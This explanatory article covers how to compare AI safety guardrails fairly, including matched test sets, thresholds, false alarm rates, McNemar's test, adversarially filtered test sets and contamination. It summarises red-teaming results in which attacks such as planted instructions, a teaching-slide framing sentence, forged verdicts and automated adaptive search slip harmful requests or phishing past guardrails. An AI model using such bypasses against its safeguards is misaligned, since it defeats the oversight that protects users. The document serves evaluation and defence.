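A gap between two guardrails' catch rates may come from the guardrails themselves or from how they were tested. To compare them fairly, testers must use the same cases, policy and definition of "caught" for both. They must also either run each guardrail at its default settings or set both to the same false alarm rate.

### What has to be equal

If two guardrails each catch 80% of frauds and each is tested on its own random sample of 100, their measured catch rates will differ by six points or more about a third of the time. Testing both on the same 100 frauds removes most of that noise.

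A guardrail looks bad when it is tested on inputs it wasn't built to detect. Li and colleagues found that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 64% of planted instructions but only 16% of harmful chatbot requests at the same threshold.

The definition of "caught" can matter just as much. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guardrails on the same prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 correctly flagged 50% of the harmful prompts and explicitly allowed 12.5%. It presumably gave no readable verdict on the other 38% or so, since it sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Its catch rate is therefore about 50% if the surrounding software lets those prompts through and 87.5% if the software blocks them.

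Prompt Guard 2's 64% catch rate depends on whether systems are compared at default settings or at equal false alarm rates. It would have caught nothing at the shared threshold of 0.5, so the researchers set its threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on harmless tool results, aiming for 1% false alarms. Many harmless results had the same score, so the actual false alarm rate was 5%.

A developer who copied the shared threshold would get Prompt Guard 2's 0% catch rate, while the 64% it caught after the researchers reset its threshold shows how well its scores separate attacks from harmless results. The choice of threshold also changes the ranking. Llama Guard 3 caught 30% of attacks with 9% false alarms, so it does better than Prompt Guard 2 at the shared threshold but worse on both measures after the reset. However, the researchers measured Prompt Guard 2's 5% false alarm rate on the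 same harmless results they had used to set its threshold.

If one guardrail catches more adversarial inputs than another and also raises fewer false alarms, the tester doesn't need to adjust their thresholds to compare them. Otherwise, the tester can adjust the thresholds until the false alarm rates are equal and then compare catch rates.

A combined score such as F1 can hide a large difference in false alarms. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares its guardrail, ARBITER, with published results for AprielGuard on a set of jailbreak prompts. Both caught 96% of the harmful prompts, and their F1 scores were close, at 98% for ARBITER and 96% for AprielGuard. But ARBITER blocked 7.6% of the harmless prompts, while AprielGuard blocked 31%. The reported figures imply about ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, so false alarms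 had little effect on F1.

The harmless prompts also have to be the same for every system. One version of ARBITER stopped 5% of the harmless prompts in one public set and 38% in another, so two guardrails with 5% false alarm rates on different sets may not be equally strict.

### Testing whether a difference is real

Suppose guardrails A and B both screen the same 200 fraudulent emails:

| | B catches | B misses |
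|---|---|---|
| A catches | 150 | 18 |
| A misses | 6 | 26 |

A catches 84% and B catches 78%. McNemar's test uses only the 24 emails on which they disagree. If b is the number that only A catches and c is the number that only B catches, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0

If the guardrails were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 6.0 or higher would occur about 1.4% of the time, so the gap is probably real. A test that treated the results as two separate samples of 200 would give a probability of about 13% and miss the difference.

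When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test is safer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes the exact test as giving the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. For 18 against 6, that probability is 2.3%.

The number of disagreements also determines how small a gap the test can detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives an approximate formula for the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

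smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(d / n)

Here d is the share of cases on which the two systems disagree, and n is the number of cases. For the 200 emails, d is 12%, so the smallest detectable gap is about 7 points. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same d would take about 1,050 emails.

A small group of test cases is rarely enough to rank systems. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for typed decision models, has about 26 test items per language. Under its stricter 1% standard, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would need a gap of 34 points to be ranked, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language. A tester with 26 emails per attack family should be just as cautious about ranking systems by family.

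Comparing many guardrails makes chance findings more likely. Young's ten guardrails form 45 pairs, so he divided the usual 5% threshold by 45 and required a probability below 0.11%. The 1.4% above would not meet that threshold. Luck also tends to inflate the top guardrail's score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, measures this inflation by picking the winner on a random half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half.

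McNemar's test assumes independent cases, so ten variants of one email don't count as ten separate disagreements.

### The mix of attacks

Even a statistically clear lead may hold only for one mix of attacks. Suppose A is better at catching emails that present fraud as something harmless (framing), and B is better at catching forged evidence:

| | Framing | Forged evidence | Overall, 80% framing | Overall, 50% framing |
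|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 72.5% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 79% | 77.5% |

A has a higher catch rate than B when framing attacks make up more than 62.5% of all attacks, and a lower one when they make up less. With enough cases, McNemar's test would show a significant lead for A on a mix above that threshold and for B on a mix below it.

The company could weight each family by its expected frequency. But if fraudsters learn that A misses half of all forgeries, they'll send more of them. Each system's lowest catch rate on any family is therefore also worth comparing, and it is 50% for A and 75% for B.

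Rankings also change between real benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested how well language models judge other models' answers. Only two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were in the top three on all three of its benchmarks. Some rankings change because the scores are so close that a small difference moves a model several places.

### Cases chosen from one system's failures

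The quickest way to build a hard test is to keep only the cases that one guardrail misses, but this makes the test unfair to that guardrail. Suppose guardrails A and B each miss 200 of the same 1,000 fraudulent emails, and 100 of those emails are missed by both. On a test made of A's 200 misses, A catches nothing and B catches half, although they have the same catch rate on the full 1,000.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on 18 language models. Their method trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of each example and removes the examples the classifiers get right. They repeated this with each of the 18 models and tested all 18 on the remaining examples.

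The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On one set, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But a filtered set was usually hardest for the model used to filter it. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking on their own filtered set, and none rose.

The filtering also favoured examples whose labels people disagreed about, so the final ranking depended heavily on disputed labels.

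Test sets that people write to fool a model show signs of the same problem. *Beat the AI* (2020) collected reading-comprehension questions written by people and kept only those that a model answered wrongly. These questions were more varied and relied less on matching words in the text. But when Phang and colleagues examined a similar set for another task, the model its writers had tried to fool scored well below chance, while most others scored near chance. Phang and colleagues had only a few such sets, so this evidence is weaker.

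The simplest correction is to keep every attack the writers try, including those that fail. If the company can label only hard cases, it can pool the attacks that each guardrail misses. For A and B, the pooled set has 300 emails, of which each guardrail catches 100. Pooling removes only the emails that both catch, which McNemar's test doesn't use. The 33% catch rate still doesn't measure how well either guardrail catches ordinary fraud.

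A third guardrail, C, would have an unfair advantage on that pooled set, because the set leaves out any email that C misses but A and B both catch. C's failures on the original 1,000 emails have to be added to the set too. Phang and colleagues also suggest using several different models to select the cases and not judging a set's difficulty by the model that selected its cases.

Selecting test cases can also favour the systems used to select them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical-safety benchmark, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused, which could raise those families' safety scores. One of its checks compares each model used for filtering with other models from the same family. A company could similarly compare guardrail A with an earlier version that was not used to choose the cases.

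### Public prompts and new ones

Developers may train a guardrail on the same public prompts that testers later use, a problem called contamination. Young looked for signs of it by comparing guardrails' accuracy on 1,300 public prompts with their accuracy on 145 new ones. Of the nine guardrails in the published comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy. It ranked first on the public prompts, with 91.0% accuracy, but fifth on the new ones, with 33.8%.

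These figures mix harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guardrail that allowed nearly everything would also lose accuracy on the new prompts. The catch rates below are estimates from Young's totals, given as ranges because the totals don't show how each guardrail handled the 10 new harmless prompts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
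|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the smaller share of harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's fall reflects worse detection, since its catch rate dropped from about 90% to about a third.

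Contamination could explain that fall. Many of the public jailbreak prompts dated from 2022 and 2023, so developers had plenty of time to train on them. But many of the public prompts also asked openly for something harmful, while the new ones put the request in the language of business or research. Young wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to work. On those with a corporate framing, the best of the ten guardrails caught only 25%.

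Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. In one published example, the sender claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. An honest vendor could ask the same thing, so the message alone gives little reason to block it. Young reports close agreement on the labels (a kappa of 0.89), but people can agree on a label that is too strict.

Greater difficulty therefore probably explains much of the fall, though the data can't rule out contamination. Young also accepts that the study can't prove contamination. A tester could separate the two explanations with four groups of prompts:

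| | Blunt wording | Professional framing |
|---|---|---|
| Public requests | original public prompts | public requests, rewritten |
| New requests | new prompts, equally blunt | new prompts, framed |

Contamination from memorised prompts would be a likely cause of the fall if Qwen3Guard caught a much smaller share of the new blunt prompts than of the public ones, but would have little to do with it if the shares were similar.

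Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little their performance falls on new prompts. That measure can favor poor guardrails, because one that flagged prompts at random would show no fall. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest fall in accuracy, 6.5 points, and caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. The catch rate on new prompts, reported with the false alarm rate, is therefore more useful than the size of the fall.

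### Eight systems under the same attacks

The study by Li and colleagues meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. This table shows how the systems performed with no attack added. Each percentage comes from 100 cases.

| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests stopped | Planted instructions caught | Phishing emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 97% | 62% |
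| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 97% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 98% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 98% | 77% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | not tested | 30% | 52% |

On planted instructions and phishing, the first six systems stopped at most 1% of harmless cases, while Llama Guard 3 stopped 9% and 10%.

Jev and GPT-6 Astra caught the same share of harmful requests, but Jev also stopped 12 more of the 100 harmless ones. Both GLM models caught more phishing emails than Jev, and the catch rates alone are enough to show that GLM-5.3's lead is statistically significant. GLM-5.3 caught 17 more emails than Jev, and the two can have disagreed on at most 59 (Jev's 38 misses plus GLM-5.3's 21). McNemar's statistic is therefore at least 17² / 59, or 4.9, which is above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. For GLM-5.2, the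 same calculation gives a minimum of only 3.7, so whether its lead is significant depends on how many emails it and Jev disagreed about, which has not been published.

Li and colleagues treat two systems as different only if their 95% intervals don't overlap, which is too strict. The teaching-slide attack got 9% of blocked requests past Jev and 25% past GLM-5.3. Because the intervals meet at 15%, they draw no conclusion, but by an ordinary test of two proportions, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time.

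#### How the ranking changed

The researchers call Jev the most robust system on chatbot requests. The teaching-slide attack succeeded least often against it, and no forged verdict got a harmful request past it. But it caught fewer phishing emails than the GLM models to begin with, and forged verdicts got more of them through.

Whether Jev leads on chatbot requests depends on the measure. After the teaching-slide attack, Jev stopped 72 of the 100 harmful requests and GLM-5.1 stopped about 76, assuming the attack didn't lead to catches that would have been missed without it. GLM-5.1 also had less than half as many false alarms without the attack. The gap of four requests could easily be chance, but these results give a company that cares about how many harmful requests get through no clear reason to prefer Jev.

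The researchers suggest that Jev does best when there is a clear rule to check and worse when it has to weigh many clues together. That would fit the results, but the evidence that it does worse at weighing clues comes from one task and one collection of English emails.

#### One sentence, opposite effects

The training-example sentence produced the study's highest attack success rate, 62% against Llama Guard 3 on phishing emails. Llama Guard 3 caught 52 of 100 emails without the sentence, and still caught about 20 of those when it was added. The sentence's success rate was 0% against Jev and between 0% and 28% against the general models.

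Prompt Guard 2 became stricter instead. This is an improvement only if harmless tool results containing the sentence still pass, so a tester should add the sentence to harmless results too. The two results also come from different tasks, so they aren't a direct comparison of the two classifiers.

### When letting a message pass may be right

The teaching-slide attack got 56% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra and 9% past Jev. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it counts in Jev's favour only if blocking is still the correct answer to the attacked message.

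The message is only a question about why someone might make a harmful request, so GPT-6 Astra may be right to let it pass. The researchers think the general models score the requested answer, while Jev scores the harmful request inside the message.

Each system had blocked 79 requests before the attack. With the attack added, Jev stopped 91% of its 79 and GPT-6 Astra stopped 44% of its own. Jev has a far better catch rate if these messages should be stopped, but a far worse false alarm rate if they should be allowed through. Jev's 27% false alarm rate on ordinary harmless requests makes the second interpretation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

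Labelling the assistant's answers to the passed messages would show how often the attack causes harm. If one in ten of those answers gave usable instructions, the attack would cause harm in about 6% of cases, not 56%.

Jev's resistance may also be fragile. The request for an explanation, without the teaching purpose, lowered its average severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, and the threshold is 2.0. The researchers warn that a slightly stronger sentence or a slightly different threshold could remove the advantage.

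### Fixed sets and adaptive attacks

In general, attacks that adapt to a guardrail's answers lower the catch rate measured on a fixed set.

A weak adaptive attack can do worse than a good fixed one. The automated search by Li and colleagues got 11 of 50 requests (22%) past GPT-6 Astra, although its pool of phrases included the teaching-slide sentence, which got 56% through on its own. This may be because the search kept phrases that lowered the probability of a harmful request, while that sentence works mainly by lowering severity. On phishing, the search got 6 or 7 of 50 emails (12% or 14%) past Jev. The best fixed forgery got 29% through, but the search's pool contained no forged fields.

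A fair comparison under adaptive attack requires the same number of attempts against each system and a pool of attack methods that doesn't favour any of them. A low success rate for one search method doesn't show that the system would withstand others.

### Using published figures

A company that can't run its own test may have to compare figures from different publications. Many papers report precision and the catch rate but not the false alarm rate. If the ratio of harmful to harmless cases is known, the reader can work it out:

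false alarm rate = catch rate × (1 / precision − 1) × (harmful cases / harmless cases)

Islam and colleagues compare ARBITER with published results on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words. ARBITER's figures imply about 1.25 harmless prompts for every harmful one. At that ratio, Llama Guard 3's catch rate of 80% and precision of 95.2% would mean a false alarm rate of about 3.2%. ARBITER caught 97% of harmful prompts, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. The estimate for Llama Guard 3 is valid only if both systems were tested on the same prompts.

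Catch rates for the same guardrail can differ widely between publications. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 80% of harmful prompts on XSTest, but only 22% in Young's study. A gap between two guardrails tested in separate publications may therefore be due more to the prompts than to the guardrails.

The same caution applies to system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model. Classifier figures from two cards are comparable only if both developers used the same cases, policy and definition of "caught", and ran the classifiers either at their default settings or at the same false alarm rate. If either card leaves out any of these details, the company should run both guardrails on its own emails before choosing.
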